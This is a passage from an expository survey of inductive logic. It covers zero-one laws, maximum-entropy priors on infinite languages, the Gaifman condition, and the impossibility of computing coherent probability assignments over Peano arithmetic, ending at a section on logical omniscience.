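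Fagin's proof uses what logicians now call extension axioms. Pick m individuals and describe how one further individual might relate to each of them and to itself. The extension axiom for that description states that, wherever m individuals of the right kind occur, such a further individual exists. With one two-place relation the description fixes 2m + 1 facts, so a given candidate fits it with probability 2^−(2m+1). The chance that all N − m candidates fail is (1 − 2^−(2m+1))^(N−m). Since there are at most N^m ways to pick the m individuals, the axiom is false with probability at most

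N^m · (1 − 2^−(2m+1))^(N−m),

and this tends to 0, because the second factor shrinks exponentially while the first grows only as a power of N. For m = 1 and N = 100 the bound is about 0.0002.

The other half of the proof is Gaifman's theorem that every sentence of the language either follows from the extension axioms or contradicts them. This holds because any two countable structures that satisfy all the axioms have the same form. One can match their individuals one at a time, alternating between the two structures, because the axioms guarantee that each individual has a partner with the right relations. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and each has a probability that tends to 1, so the probability of either the sentence or its negation also tends to 1.

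This is a strange outcome for a method that was meant to express ignorance. A reasoner who spreads belief evenly over all structures, and lets their size grow, ends up certain of every general statement about R. Carnap's preferred measure does not escape. Its counterpart for structures counts one structure of each form, and Fagin proves that the limits are then the same for every relational language. (Carnap had already shown that they are 0 or 1 when all predicates are one-place.)

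Names and function signs allow limiting probabilities other than 0 and 1. If c is a name, "c is F" keeps probability 1/2 as N grows. If f is a one-place function sign, "f(x) is never equal to x" has probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which tends to 1/e, or about 0.37. The usual language of arithmetic also has two-place functions, + and ×. Compton, Henson and Shelah show in *Nonconvergence, undecidability, and intractability in asymptotic problems* that some first-order sentences about two-place functions have no limiting probability, and that no program can decide which sentences have a limit below a given bound. The same is true of a two-place relation combined with a linear order.

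### What happens to arithmetic

PA can be written without function signs by replacing "the successor of x" with a relation S(x, y), meaning that y is the successor of x, and treating addition and multiplication similarly. The axioms must then include statements that the function signs used to guarantee, such as "every number has exactly one successor". Under equal weights, a given individual in a structure with N individuals has exactly one successor with probability N·2^−N, so all of them do with probability (N·2^−N)^N. This is about 8 × 10^−21 for N = 10 and tends to 0 as N grows. The conjunction of this sentence with the rest of PA can have no higher probability, so a reasoner who uses equal weights is certain from the start that the axioms of arithmetic are false.

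Counting only the structures in which the axioms hold does not repair this for PA, because no finite structure satisfies its axioms. PA implies that different numbers have different successors and that zero is not a successor. If there were only N numbers, their N different successors would include every number, even zero. So for every N, the fraction of PA's structures of size N in which a sentence holds is 0/0.

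Much weaker premises cause the same trouble. In *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture*, Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2021) give a sentence saying that a relation is a strict ordering and that everything has something above it. The sentence is true of the natural numbers under "less than" but false in every finite structure. They call this the finite model problem.

One could weaken the axioms to allow a largest number, and count the initial segments 0, 1, ..., N−1 with addition and multiplication cut off at the top. There is only one such structure for each N, up to renaming, so the fraction of structures of size N in which a sentence holds is always 0 or 1. For "the largest number is even", the fraction alternates between 0 and 1 as N grows, without converging.

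### Conditioning on a premise

Premises that do have finite structures can also cause this kind of oscillation. Fagin considers the sentence "everyone has exactly one partner", which can hold only if the number of individuals is even, and "everyone except one individual has exactly one partner", which requires an odd number. If the premise is that one of these sentences is true, the probability of the first is 1 for even N and 0 for odd N, so it has no limit.

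An average over N would give 1/2 in this case, but *Asymptotic conditional probabilities* (Grove, Halpern and Koller, 1996) reports that for some premises the limit does not exist on any reasonable notion of a limit. The paper credits Liogon'kiĭ with the first examples of missing limits and with the proof that no program can decide whether the limit exists. It goes on to find that the problems of deciding whether the limit is well defined, whether it exists, and whether it lies in a given interval are all "highly undecidable". One source of the difficulty is that a premise with no finite structures gives no fractions to take a limit of, and Boris Trakhtenbrot had proved in 1950 that no program can tell which sentences have a finite structure.

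Counting worlds works much better if every predicate is one-place, and it then leads to maximum entropy. Suppose the language has predicates G and H, and the premise is that 70% of individuals are G. Each world divides its N individuals among four combinations of the predicates. The number of worlds with given fractions is roughly 2^(N × entropy), with the entropy of the fractions measured in bits. The fractions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 satisfy the premise, and so do 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, since both put 70% of individuals in the two combinations with G. Their entropies differ by only 0.035 bits, but with 1,000 individuals, nearly 30 billion times as many worlds have the second set of fractions. As N grows, almost all the worlds that satisfy the premise have fractions close to those with the highest entropy. An earlier paper by Grove, Halpern and Koller, *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*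 (1994), shows that this can often be used to calculate the limits. The paper also notes that a single two-place predicate is enough to bring back the undecidability, and arithmetic needs at least one.

### Two accounts of maximum entropy on an infinite language

One can also try to maximise entropy for the infinite language directly, without counting finite worlds. Let the language have infinitely many names t1, t2, t3, ..., and assume that every individual has a name. There are infinitely many complete descriptions of the world, so there is no single entropy sum to maximise. But for each n, only finitely many state descriptions involve just the first n names, and every probability function P has an entropy over them, H_n(P). There are two ways to get from these entropies to an answer for the whole language.

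Barnett and Jeff Paris proposed the first in 2008, and Paris and Soroush Rafiee Rad developed it further. For each n, they reinterpret the premises as if t1 to tn were the only individuals, so that "everything is F" becomes "t1 is F and ... and tn is F", and "something is F" becomes "t1 is F or ... or tn is F". They find the assignment with the highest entropy that satisfies these premises, then take the limit as n grows.

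Jon Williamson's account leaves the premises as they are and compares whole probability functions. P has greater entropy than Q if H_n(P) is larger than H_n(Q) for all sufficiently large n. A function that satisfies the premises is maximal if no other function that satisfies them has greater entropy. The ordering is only partial, since which of H_n(P) and H_n(Q) is larger may keep changing as n grows, so there may be no maximal function or more than one.

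If there are no premises, both accounts choose the uniform function, which gives equal weight to all state descriptions over the first n names, for every n. Maximum entropy on an infinite language therefore starts from the measure that Carnap rejected, and this measure obeys a version of the zero-one law. *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic* (Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson, 2022) gives a short argument. Under the uniform function, sentences with no names in common are independent. A sentence φ without names has no name in common with itself, so P(φ) = P(φ∧φ) = P(φ)², and P(φ) must be 0 or 1.

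Williamson has conjectured that the two accounts agree whenever the limit exists and satisfies the premises. If they do, that would be some reason to think there is one right inductive logic, which Carnap looked for but did not find. The next table summarizes the results for a single consistent premise. It combines the survey in the 2021 paper by Landes and colleagues with that paper's own theorem about premises of the form "for all ...".

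| Form of the premise | Williamson's maximal function | Paris's limit |
|---|---|---|
| no quantifiers | exists and is unique | exists and agrees |
| there is ... | exists and is unique | exists and agrees |
| for all ... | exists and is unique | exists and agrees |
| there is ... such that for all ... | sometimes does not exist | sometimes undefined |
| for all ... there is ... | open in general | sometimes undefined |

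Some axioms of arithmetic don't fit the first three rows. "Every number has a successor" has the form in the last row, and the induction axioms include sentences with any number of alternating quantifiers.

The order of the names also matters. Landes and colleagues (2022) construct functions P and Q for which renumbering the individuals reverses which function has the higher entropy. Under P, fair coin flips decide the outcomes for some names and the others are settled in advance, while under Q every name gets a moderately biased coin. In one numbering, the entropies of P are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, ... bits, always higher than those of Q, which are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.3, 2.8, .... In another numbering, P has 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, ... and Q has 0.6, 1.2, 1.7, 2.3, 2.8, ..., so P is always lower. This dependence on numbering makes the comparison an odd measure of ignorance. However, the same paper shows that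 the order doesn't affect the final answer if the premise has positive probability under the uniform function.

### Premises with positive probability

The 2022 paper also shows that if the uniform function gives such a premise φ positive probability, the only maximal entropy function that makes φ certain is the uniform function conditioned on φ. This is expected on a finite language, since conditioning leaves equal weights on the state descriptions consistent with φ. The hard part of the proof is showing that no other function has higher entropy on the infinite language. A competing function would have to put some weight on a part of φ that has probability 0 under the uniform function. For large n, that weight falls on a vanishing fraction of the state descriptions, which lowers the function's entropy too much.

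For example, conditioning on the premise "t1 is F, or something bears R to everything" makes "t1 is F" certain, because the second alternative has probability 0 under the uniform function. Yet the premise allows "t1 is F" to be false. Landes and colleagues prove that any premise with positive probability reduces in this way to a sentence without quantifiers, and they count this as an advantage of the approach. The reduction makes calculation easier, and Williamson reports that a program can use it to decide a large class of inferences. He also reports a less welcome consequence, that sentences without names still have probability 0 or 1 after the reasoner accepts premises of this sort, so the reasoner starts out certain about every general statement and has no reason to reconsider.

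A reasoner who learns consistent premises one at a time can also reach one that has probability 0, which rules out conditioning on it. An example is the pair "t1 is F, or everything is G" and "t1 is not F, or everything is G", which Landes and colleagues use for a related purpose. Each has probability 1/2, and together they are equivalent to "everything is G", which is consistent. But a reasoner who conditions on the first becomes certain that t1 is F, and then gives the second probability 0.

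Few general statements have positive probability. Landes and colleagues showed in 2021 that a sentence of the form "for all ..." does only if some finite list of facts about named individuals proves it. "If anything is F, then t1 is F" has probability 1/2, and it follows from the single fact "t1 is F". No finite list of such facts proves "Everything is F", so that sentence has probability 0.

PA fails the condition because its axiom "every number has exactly one successor" has probability 0 under the uniform function. Separate coin flips determine whether t1, t2, t3 and so on are successors of t1. With probability 1, infinitely many of the flips come up heads, so t1 has infinitely many successors. Conditioning on the axiom would therefore mean dividing by zero.

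### Premises with probability zero

A premise with probability 0 can still have a maximal entropy function. For example, every function that satisfies "everything is F" assigns probability 1 to each individual being F, and the reasoner can spread belief evenly over whatever else the language describes. Premises like "something bears R to everything" cause the difficulty. If R means "is less than or equal to", this premise is the theorem of PA that there is a smallest number.

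The 2022 paper proves that no function is maximal for this premise, because any candidate P can be improved. Build a new function P′ by moving every individual one place down the list of names, so that t2 takes over the role of t1, and so on. Then let fair coins decide what t1 bears R to. P′ still satisfies the premise that some individual bears R to everything, and its entropies are at least as high as those of P, because t1 now behaves as randomly as possible. The average of P and P′ satisfies the premise too. Its entropy is strictly higher than that of P from some n on, because averaging two different distributions with entropies at least as high as P's always produces a higher entropy than P's. The proof covers this premise alone, not all of PA's axioms, but Landes and colleagues extend it to sentences with longer chains of alternating quantifiers.

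Paris's limits go wrong on the same premise. Among worlds of size n that satisfy it, each of the n individuals is equally likely to be a witness, and for large n there is nearly always just one. The chance that the witness is among the first hundred individuals is about 100/n, which tends to 0. In the limit no named individual is a witness. Sentences without quantifiers get the same probabilities as under the uniform function, which gives the premise probability 0.

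The 2022 paper offers a partial remedy. One part is to require that P have more entropy than Q under every renumbering of the individuals that the premises do not mention, so that moving witnesses down the list gives no advantage. The other is to accept any function whose entropy is high enough for the purpose at hand. For example, one could give each individual the same small probability s of being a witness, independently of the others. The chance of at least one witness among the first k is then 1 − (1−s)^k, which tends to 1 as k grows for any positive s. With s = 0.01 it is 63% for the first hundred individuals, and with s = 0.001 it is 10%. A smaller s always gives more entropy, but s = 0 violates the premise. The policy is workable, but the user has to choose s because the principle of maximum entropy does not determine it.

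### Does the evidence do the learning?

Besides symmetry, defenders of maximum entropy can appeal to Williamson's argument from losses. Suppose that a reasoner who gives probability p to what turns out to be true loses −log p, and that the true chances could be any that are compatible with the evidence. Then the probability function with maximal entropy has the smallest worst-case expected loss. The theorem behind this argument assumes that the premises are equivalent to a finite list of constraints on quantifier-free sentences. PA's axioms are not, so the argument does not apply to arithmetic.

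He also replies to the complaint that equal weights prevent learning. He thinks Carnap was wrong to build learning into the prior, and that reasoners should instead use statistics earlier, when they decide what the premises are. Someone who has observed a sample of individuals first works out a confidence interval for the frequency of F, say 0.7 to 0.8, and then adds the premise that each unobserved individual is F with a probability in that interval. Maximum entropy then selects 0.7, the value in the interval closest to 1/2. On this view, it doesn't matter that samples leave the uniform function's probabilities for unobserved individuals unchanged, since nobody should apply that function to a bare list of observations.

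Keeping the two steps apart lets a reasoner choose a statistical method that takes the order of the individuals into account. Carnap's measures ignore that order, and Williamson points out that this is not always appropriate. Primes, for example, become rarer as numbers grow. Of the first million whole numbers, 78,498 are prime, so Carnap's formula with λ = 2 would give any further number a probability of about 7.8% of being prime, even near 10^100, where the sensible figure is about 0.4%.

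The reply works less well for general statements. Suppose someone has checked a million even numbers without finding an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. A standard 95% interval for the frequency of successes runs from about 0.999997 to 1. Maximum entropy assigns the lower end to every unchecked case and treats the cases as independent, because nothing in the premises connects them. The next case is then nearly certain to hold, as it should be. But the probability that the next million cases all hold is only about 5%, and the probability that all the unchecked cases hold is 0, so the reasoner is still certain that the conjecture is false.

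Giving the general statement a positive probability as a premise can avoid this. In an example that Williamson and his co-authors use, the premise is that "everything is F" has probability 0.7. The maximal entropy function then gives "t1 is F" probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, and after ten positive cases the next has probability 0.9998. However, neither the sample nor the maximisation of entropy supplies the 0.7, and for an unproved conjecture that number is what the reasoner wanted a prior to provide.

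Williamson's logic also requires logical omniscience, which creates a further problem for treating calculations as a sample. If the premises include the axioms of arithmetic, the ticket on the trillionth prime already costs a dollar, and tables of last digits add nothing. If the premises leave the axioms out, the tables are just data about unexplained symbols, and the reasoner cannot use the theorem that explains the tables.

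## Arithmetic, the Gaifman condition and what can be computed (1956–2026)

### Putnam's two demands

Carnap's measures give the axioms of arithmetic probability 0 before any evidence comes in. The obvious repair is to give them probability 1 instead and ask which probabilities the other sentences can then have. Putnam (1956), in *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages*, took up the common complaint that Carnap had defined degrees of confirmation only for extremely simple languages, while a language for all of empirical science would have to be far richer.

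In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) draw two demands on an inductive logic from Hilary Putnam's papers. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, since Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. They take the first demand to require at least the language of arithmetic, which Carnap himself had suggested as a base language in a short passage of his 1950 book. Physics also needs real and complex analysis. For the second demand, they ideally want the probabilities to be computable.

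In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild defends that standard with the principle that "ought" implies "can". If no program can follow a norm, no real reasoner is at fault for breaking it. The standard is generous because it ignores limits on time and memory, and most of the probability measures that statisticians use already meet it. The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that theories of this sort have no principled way to say which human limitations excuse a reasoner. Lopez-Wild answers that computability is the same limit for everyone.

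In 1963 Putnam showed that the two demands conflict. His argument uses a prior's own probabilities to construct a counterexample to it. In a simple example using Carnap's preferred measure (λ = 2), each new individual in a sequence is F exactly when the measure gives F a probability of 1/2 or less.

| Individual | Probability of F | Outcome | Probability given to that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | F | 1/2 |
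| 2 | 2/3 | not F | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | F | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | not F | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | F | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | not F | 3/7 |

The outcomes alternate, but the measure never gives the next one a probability above 1/2. The first n outcomes therefore have joint probability at most 2^−n, so the hypothesis that they alternate forever has probability 0. A better prior would predict this pattern, but the same construction applied to that prior produces a pattern it fails to predict.

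Gaifman, in *Probability and Statistics*, concludes that a prior able to learn every consistent hypothesis of a language can be defined only in a more expressive language. In his practical example, a long record of tosses fits a coin that lands heads between 55% and 60% of the time. Someone then claims that a chip inside the coin produces the results by a certain algorithm, and the next 50 tosses match the algorithm. Anyone would switch to the new hypothesis, but a prior restricted to coins with fixed biases cannot reach it by conditioning. Gaifman regards this trade-off between open-mindedness and complexity as a neglected subject. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin's work seemed to restore a universal mechanical rule for induction, but Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that Putnam's kind of argument defeats it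 too.

Putnam's sequence concerns facts about the world, and whoever defines the prior can take the arithmetic for granted. When the arithmetic is also uncertain, the Gaifman condition, which looks harmless, creates a different obstacle.

### When every object has a name

Gaifman introduced the condition in his 1964 paper, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him in 1966. An assignment P satisfies the Gaifman condition if, for every formula φ(n),

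P(for all n, φ(n)) = the limit of P(φ(0)∧...∧φ(n)) as n grows.

Taking negations gives an equivalent version for "there is". The probability that some number satisfies φ is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers 0, ..., n satisfies φ.

Suppose the individuals are swans, numbered in the order they are observed. A naturalist gives probability 1/2 to "all swans are white", 1/4 to "the first swan is the first exception", 1/8 to "the second swan is the first exception", and so on. The probability that the first n swans are all white is then 1/2 + 2^−(n+1), which tends to 1/2, as the condition requires. After ten white swans the hypothesis has probability 0.5/0.5005, or about 0.999. For any general statement with positive probability, if the probability that its first n instances all hold falls to the probability of the statement itself as n grows, then the statement's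 conditional probability given those instances rises to 1. A reasoner who wants to learn general truths from instances therefore has good reason to want the condition.

Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows from the coherence axioms if we consider only worlds in which every object has one of the names. The set of worlds where "some swan is not white" holds is then the union of the set where swan 1 is not white, the set where swan 2 is not white, and so on. The measure of this countable union is the limit, as n grows, of the measure of the union of the first n sets, which is what the condition states. They find the restriction to named objects very natural. Even someone who believes in uncountably many individuals may want an inductive logic only for those that people will actually meet, and people meet them one after another.

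The names in arithmetic are the numerals 0, 1, 2, ..., but some consistent extensions of PA require objects that no numeral names. One example is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. This theory implies that some number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA, but PA proves of each numeral that it does not code such a proof. Any structure that satisfies the theory must therefore contain an extra "number" larger than every ordinary one. Logicians call such structures nonstandard.

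A coherent assignment may put weight 0.4 on completions of this kind and so give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.6, even though the sentence "none of the numbers from 0 to n codes a proof of a contradiction" has probability 1 for every n. The Gaifman condition rules this out because it requires the probability of "PA is consistent" to equal the limit of these probabilities, which is 1. Without the condition, a reasoner with this assignment cannot raise the 0.6 by checking more numbers, because every instance was certain from the start.

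The problem described next arises when every object must be named by a numeral. Williamson's inductive logic also names every individual, but its names t1, t2, t3, ... have no fixed connection with 0, 1, 2, ..., so some of them could name the extra elements of a countable nonstandard structure.

### The collapse into truth

Over PA, only one coherent assignment satisfies the Gaifman condition for numerals. It gives probability 1 to every sentence true of the ordinary natural numbers and 0 to every false one. Mercier and colleagues prove this by induction on sentence complexity.

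The simplest arithmetical sentences are those that a finite computation can check, such as "100 is the sum of two primes". PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so a coherent prior assigns them probability 1 and 0 respectively.

Goldbach's conjecture adds one quantifier. If it is true, PA proves every instance and therefore every finite conjunction of instances. These conjunctions all have probability 1, so by the Gaifman condition the conjecture does too. If the conjecture is false, some even number is an exception. Every conjunction that includes the instance for that number has probability 0, and so does the conjecture.

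The twin prime conjecture adds another quantifier. For a given n, the sentence "there is a pair of twin primes beyond n" has only one quantifier, so by the previous step it has probability 1 if true and 0 if false. If the conjecture is true, all these sentences have probability 1. Coherence implies that P(φ∧ψ) is at least P(φ) + P(ψ) − 1, so their finite conjunctions also have probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the conjecture. If there are only finitely many twin primes, one of these sentences has probability 0, and so does the conjecture, because it implies that sentence.

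The same step works at every level. Each sentence of arithmetic is provably equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front. If that sentence begins with "for all n", remove the quantifier and put in numerals. The resulting instances have one quantifier fewer, so they already have their true values, and the condition passes the right value on to the whole sentence. If it begins with "there is", apply the argument to its negation. (The proof that Mercier and colleagues print starts one level too high, with sentences that already need the condition, and one of its axioms has a product in place of a sum. Neither slip affects the result.)

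A logically omniscient reasoner is certain of every theorem of PA but can still be unsure about independent sentences. A reasoner who also satisfies the Gaifman condition gives every sentence of arithmetic probability 0 or 1. Such a reasoner could never have given the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 0.9, and must give "PA is consistent" probability 1 if it is true. The coin-flipping priors from families of generators therefore all violate the condition. For example, if "PA is consistent" is the first generator, it has probability 1/2 even though each of its instances has probability 1.

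The assignment P also cannot be computed, or even defined by an arithmetical formula. A formula defines P if, for every sentence φ and every positive integer n, it picks out a fraction within 1/n of P(φ), with sentences represented by code numbers. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth, and his argument also applies to P. If some arithmetical formula defined P, Gödel's method of self-reference would yield a sentence τ that is true exactly when P(τ) is less than 1/2. If τ were true, P(τ) would be 1, so τ would be false. If τ were false, P(τ) would be 0, so τ would be true.

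Arithmetical formulas can define whatever a program computes, the limits of a program's successive guesses, the limits of such limits, and so on for any fixed number of repetitions. None of these procedures yields P.

### Gaifman and Snir's restriction

Gaifman and Snir were aware of the problem when they published their framework in 1982. Their language combines the language of arithmetic, which has the same interpretation in every world, with empirical predicates and function signs whose interpretation varies between worlds, such as H(n) for "the nth toss lands heads". Every world has the ordinary natural numbers as its objects, so the Gaifman condition holds, and purely mathematical sentences have probability 1 or 0.

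Gaifman and Snir observe that no arithmetical formula can define all the values of such a probability function, but that its values on a much smaller class, the elementary sentences, fix the rest. Elementary sentences combine basic empirical facts, such as H(3) and H(7), using "and", "or" and "not". Gaifman and Snir therefore call a probability function definable if an arithmetical formula defines its values on elementary sentences. For example, a coin with bias p gives k particular heads and l particular tails the probability p^k·(1−p)^l. If a program can compute p, the function counts as computable, even though no program could compute its values for every sentence of the language.

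In this framework, as evidence about the basic facts accumulates, the conditional probability of every hypothesis in the language converges with probability 1 to its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Two reasoners whose priors give probability 0 to the same sentences will also, with probability 1, end up agreeing. Gaifman calls this an inner justification because "with probability 1" means according to the reasoner's own prior. The framework also makes Putnam's trade-off precise, since a prior has to be harder to define if it is to give positive probability to the consistent sentences of a wider class.

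Mercier and colleagues object that the restriction removes the reason for having arithmetic in the language. Elementary sentences contain no arithmetical vocabulary apart from numerals. A definable prior in this sense assigns probabilities to sentences about tosses and swans, and trying to extend it to every sentence runs into Tarski's theorem again.

The objection is somewhat too strong for sentences that mix the two vocabularies, such as "every toss with a prime number lands heads". A program can work out which tosses have prime numbers and, for a fair coin, compute that the first k of them all land heads with probability 2^−k. These numbers are upper bounds on the probability of the whole sentence, so the prior does give access to a hypothesis with some arithmetic in it. But Mercier and colleagues are right about pure arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir assume the mathematics, and their framework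 gives no way to work out what a reasoner should pay for a ticket on Goldbach's conjecture.

A different compromise would keep arithmetic but limit how many times a sentence can alternate between "for all" and "there is". For any fixed limit, arithmetic can define truth for the sentences within it, so priors over them can be definable. A computable prior of this kind would cover only sentences whose quantifiers have explicit bounds, such as "every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes". Mercier and colleagues call this restriction draconian. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that requiring the Gaifman condition only for Π1 sentences leads to trouble with Π2 sentences.

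### No coherent assignment is computable

The remaining option is to give up the Gaifman condition. This also requires giving up the restriction to worlds where numerals name everything, since that restriction implies the condition. Mercier and colleagues replace truth in those worlds with provability in PA, which leads back to plain coherence over PA. Sentences independent of PA can then have probabilities between 0 and 1 again.

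This is a much weaker requirement, but no program can meet it. Mercier and colleagues prove this by assuming that some coherent assignment P is computable and using P to compute a completion of PA.

List all the sentences of arithmetic as φ1, φ2, φ3, .... The program goes down the list and accepts either φ or ¬φ at each step, so that the conjunction C of everything accepted so far always has positive probability. Let φ be the next sentence. By the third coherence axiom,

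P(C) = P(C∧φ) + P(C∧¬φ).

The left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive. The program estimates both terms with smaller and smaller margins of error. When an estimate exceeds its margin of error, the term must be positive, so the program accepts the corresponding sentence. This must happen eventually, because the larger term is at least half of P(C).

The program cannot wait to determine whether P(C∧φ) is positive before considering ¬φ. Suppose P(C∧φ) is 0 and P(C∧¬φ) is 0.2. No estimate can show that the first probability is exactly 0, because every estimate also allows a tiny positive value. But an estimate of 0.2 for the second, with a margin of error of 0.1, shows that it is positive, so the program can accept ¬φ and continue.

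The accepted sentences form a completion of PA. They settle every sentence, and they include every theorem because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the program never accepts it. They are also consistent with PA. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, so PA would refute their conjunction, which would then have probability 0.

Running the program until it reaches a given sentence shows whether the completion contains that sentence. So a program can list the whole completion, which can then serve as the axioms of a consistent theory that includes PA. By Rosser's theorem, such a theory leaves some sentence undecided, which contradicts the fact that a completion decides every sentence. Therefore, no coherent assignment over PA is computable.

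A program also cannot approximate the probabilities from only one side. Suppose it produced lower bounds that converge to P(φ) for every φ. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), subtracting the lower bounds for ¬φ from 1 would give upper bounds that converge to P(φ). The program could then compute P(φ) to within any chosen margin of error, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a program that produces only upper bounds.

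The result depends on both certainty about the theorems and additivity, which is why the proof uses completions. Mercier and colleagues think it is perhaps not very surprising in retrospect, because a function that gives every theorem probability 1 needs some means of recognising theorems, and no program can decide which sentences are theorems. This explanation leaves out additivity. The rule "give every sentence probability 1" is computable and makes every theorem certain, although it is incoherent. A coherent assignment can also give probability 1 to independent sentences, so a reasoner who knew its exact values might still be unable to tell which sentences PA proves.

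The theorem applies to every coherent assignment, whether uniform, biased or absurd. It also implies that any program that assigns probabilities to all sentences of arithmetic violates a coherence axiom somewhere. For example, the program may give a theorem a probability below 1, or its probabilities for φ∧ψ and φ∧¬ψ may not add up to its probability for φ.

### Guesses that settle eventually

Some coherent assignments are computable in the limit. Mercier and colleagues build one from an observation by the logician Solomon Feferman, who showed in 1960 how to define a completion of PA within arithmetic. The construction starts with the theorems of PA and goes through the list of sentences. It adds each sentence unless the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it adds the negation. Every step preserves consistency, so the result is a completion. The assignment gives probability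 1 to the sentences in the completion and 0 to the rest.

A program cannot carry out these steps exactly, because it cannot determine whether a refutation exists that it has not yet found. But it can make provisional choices. At stage s it spends s steps looking for refutations and accepts every sentence for which it finds none. If it later finds a refutation of an accepted sentence, it switches to the negation and reconsiders every sentence further down the list.

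The choice for the first sentence changes at most once, from acceptance to rejection. While that choice stands, the choice for the second also changes at most once, and so on. The choices for the first n sentences therefore change at most 2^n − 1 times, or 1,023 times for ten sentences. Every choice eventually settles, but nothing limits how long this takes, and choices that have stayed the same for a billion steps may still change.

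This is a poor prior. If the list begins with "PA is inconsistent", the program accepts that sentence and never finds a refutation, so the reasoner is certain of a falsehood. A list that begins with "PA is consistent" makes the reasoner certain of the opposite. Conditioning changes nothing, since every probability is already 0 or 1.

Mixing several completions helps. Mercier and colleagues do this by starting the construction from different statements about empirical predicates and weighting the resulting completions. Any independent sentence of arithmetic works just as well. For example, one completion can start from "PA is consistent" with weight 0.7, and another from "PA is inconsistent" with weight 0.3. The mixture is coherent, and its probabilities are still computable in the limit. A reasoner who accepts that PA is consistent drops the second completion, which may change the probabilities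 of many other sentences. However, the reasoner can learn nothing further, because only one completion remains.

An infinite mixture avoids this. For each i, the program moves the ith sentence to the front of the list, runs the construction, and gives the resulting completion weight 2^−i. Every sentence that PA does not refute has positive probability, because the completion that starts from it contains it. The mixture is coherent, and it remains computable in the limit because the completions after the first twenty contribute less than one millionth in total and the program can add them gradually. The Demski prior, which comes from drawing random sentences and discarding those that contradict earlier draws, is another coherent assignment computable in the limit.

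Mercier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a probability that a program can compute only in the limit is as useless in practice as one that arithmetic cannot define. At any finite stage, the reasoner does not know how close the current guess is to the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low.

Another possible objection is that the infinite computation yields only a prior, while a reasoner who learns from evidence needs conditional probabilities. Mercier and colleagues reply that conditional probabilities are ratios of prior ones and so are also computable in the limit, but find this unsatisfying because the same guarantees are missing. Such priors could be defended on the grounds that statisticians routinely rely on long-run results, but Mercier and colleagues answer that sensible statisticians trust a long-run result only if they know that it sets in reasonably fast,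 and nobody knows how fast the guesses converge with these priors.

No better construction could supply that knowledge. Suppose a program could compute a bound on the remaining error for every sentence at every stage, and the bound for each sentence shrank to zero. The program could then run until the bound was small enough and output its current guess. That would make the assignment computable, which the theorem rules out.

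Their verdict is fair about the final values, but it leaves open whether the guesses along the way could be reasonable beliefs, just as 25 cents is a reasonable price for the ticket on the trillionth prime until someone does the calculation.

### What this means for uniform priors

The theorem explains why no program can list a family of independent generators for PA. If a program could, another program could take any sentence φ and search through proofs until it found a Boolean combination of finitely many generators that PA proves equivalent to φ. The search would always succeed, because the family generates every sentence, up to provable equivalence. The program could then use a truth table to compute the fraction of rows in which the combination is true. For a combination of five generators that is true in 12 of the 32 rows, it would report 0.375.

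Flipping a fair coin for each generator gives exactly these probabilities, and they are coherent. A program would therefore compute a coherent assignment over PA, which is impossible whatever family one chooses.

A program can still find a family of generators in the limit. The construction of each generator depends on whether a pattern of earlier generators leaves the next sentence open or settles it. The program can assume that the sentence is open until it finds a proof or refutation, and revise the generator if it does. Each generator changes only finitely often, so the coin-flip probabilities are computable in the limit. Like someone who uses Feferman's completion, a reasoner who spreads belief evenly in this way makes guesses that eventually settle, but has no way to know when they have. Maximum entropy can do no better if it takes PA's axioms as premises, because any assignment it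 selects must make all of PA's theorems certain, and no program can compute such an assignment.

A program can compute the measure that gives state descriptions equal weights. In a relational language without names, the program only has to search for a proof or refutation of the sentence from the extension axioms. This does not contradict the theorem, because the measure is coherent over bare logic but not over PA. It assigns probability 0 to the axioms of arithmetic.

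Every computable assignment that is coherent over bare logic must also give arithmetic probability zero. In 1950 Raphael Robinson published a finite list of arithmetical axioms, without induction, to which Rosser's theorem already applies. Suppose a computable assignment gave the conjunction of these axioms positive probability. A program could accept the conjunction first and then go down the list of sentences as before, always keeping the probability of what it has accepted above zero. This would produce a computable completion of Robinson's axioms, which Rosser's theorem rules out. So any computable coherent assignment, whether or not it weights worlds equally, must give probability 1 from the start to the claim that Robinson's axioms are not all true.

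## Probabilities for reasoners who cannot complete their proofs (1967–2004)

Logical omniscience, the requirement that a reasoner be certain of every theorem, is a problem even for questions that a program could settle with enough time. For every n, PA proves or refutes "the nth decimal digit of π is 7", so a coherent reasoner must already be certain of the 10^100th digit.

The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated a difficulty for the theory of personal probability with the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking (2012), *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, takes up this example.

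Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7 costs 8 cents, and the buyer gives 7 a probability of 1/10. Buying without calculating has an expected profit of 2 cents. A buyer who calculates first will buy only if the digit is 7, and will then make 92 cents. This raises the expected profit to 9.2 cents, so the calculation is worth 7.2 cents. If it costs more than that, the buyer does better not to calculate. This reasoning requires the buyer to give probability 1/10 to a sentence that is either a theorem or refutable, but coherence over PA requires that such a sentence have probability 1 or 0.

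### Possible until refuted

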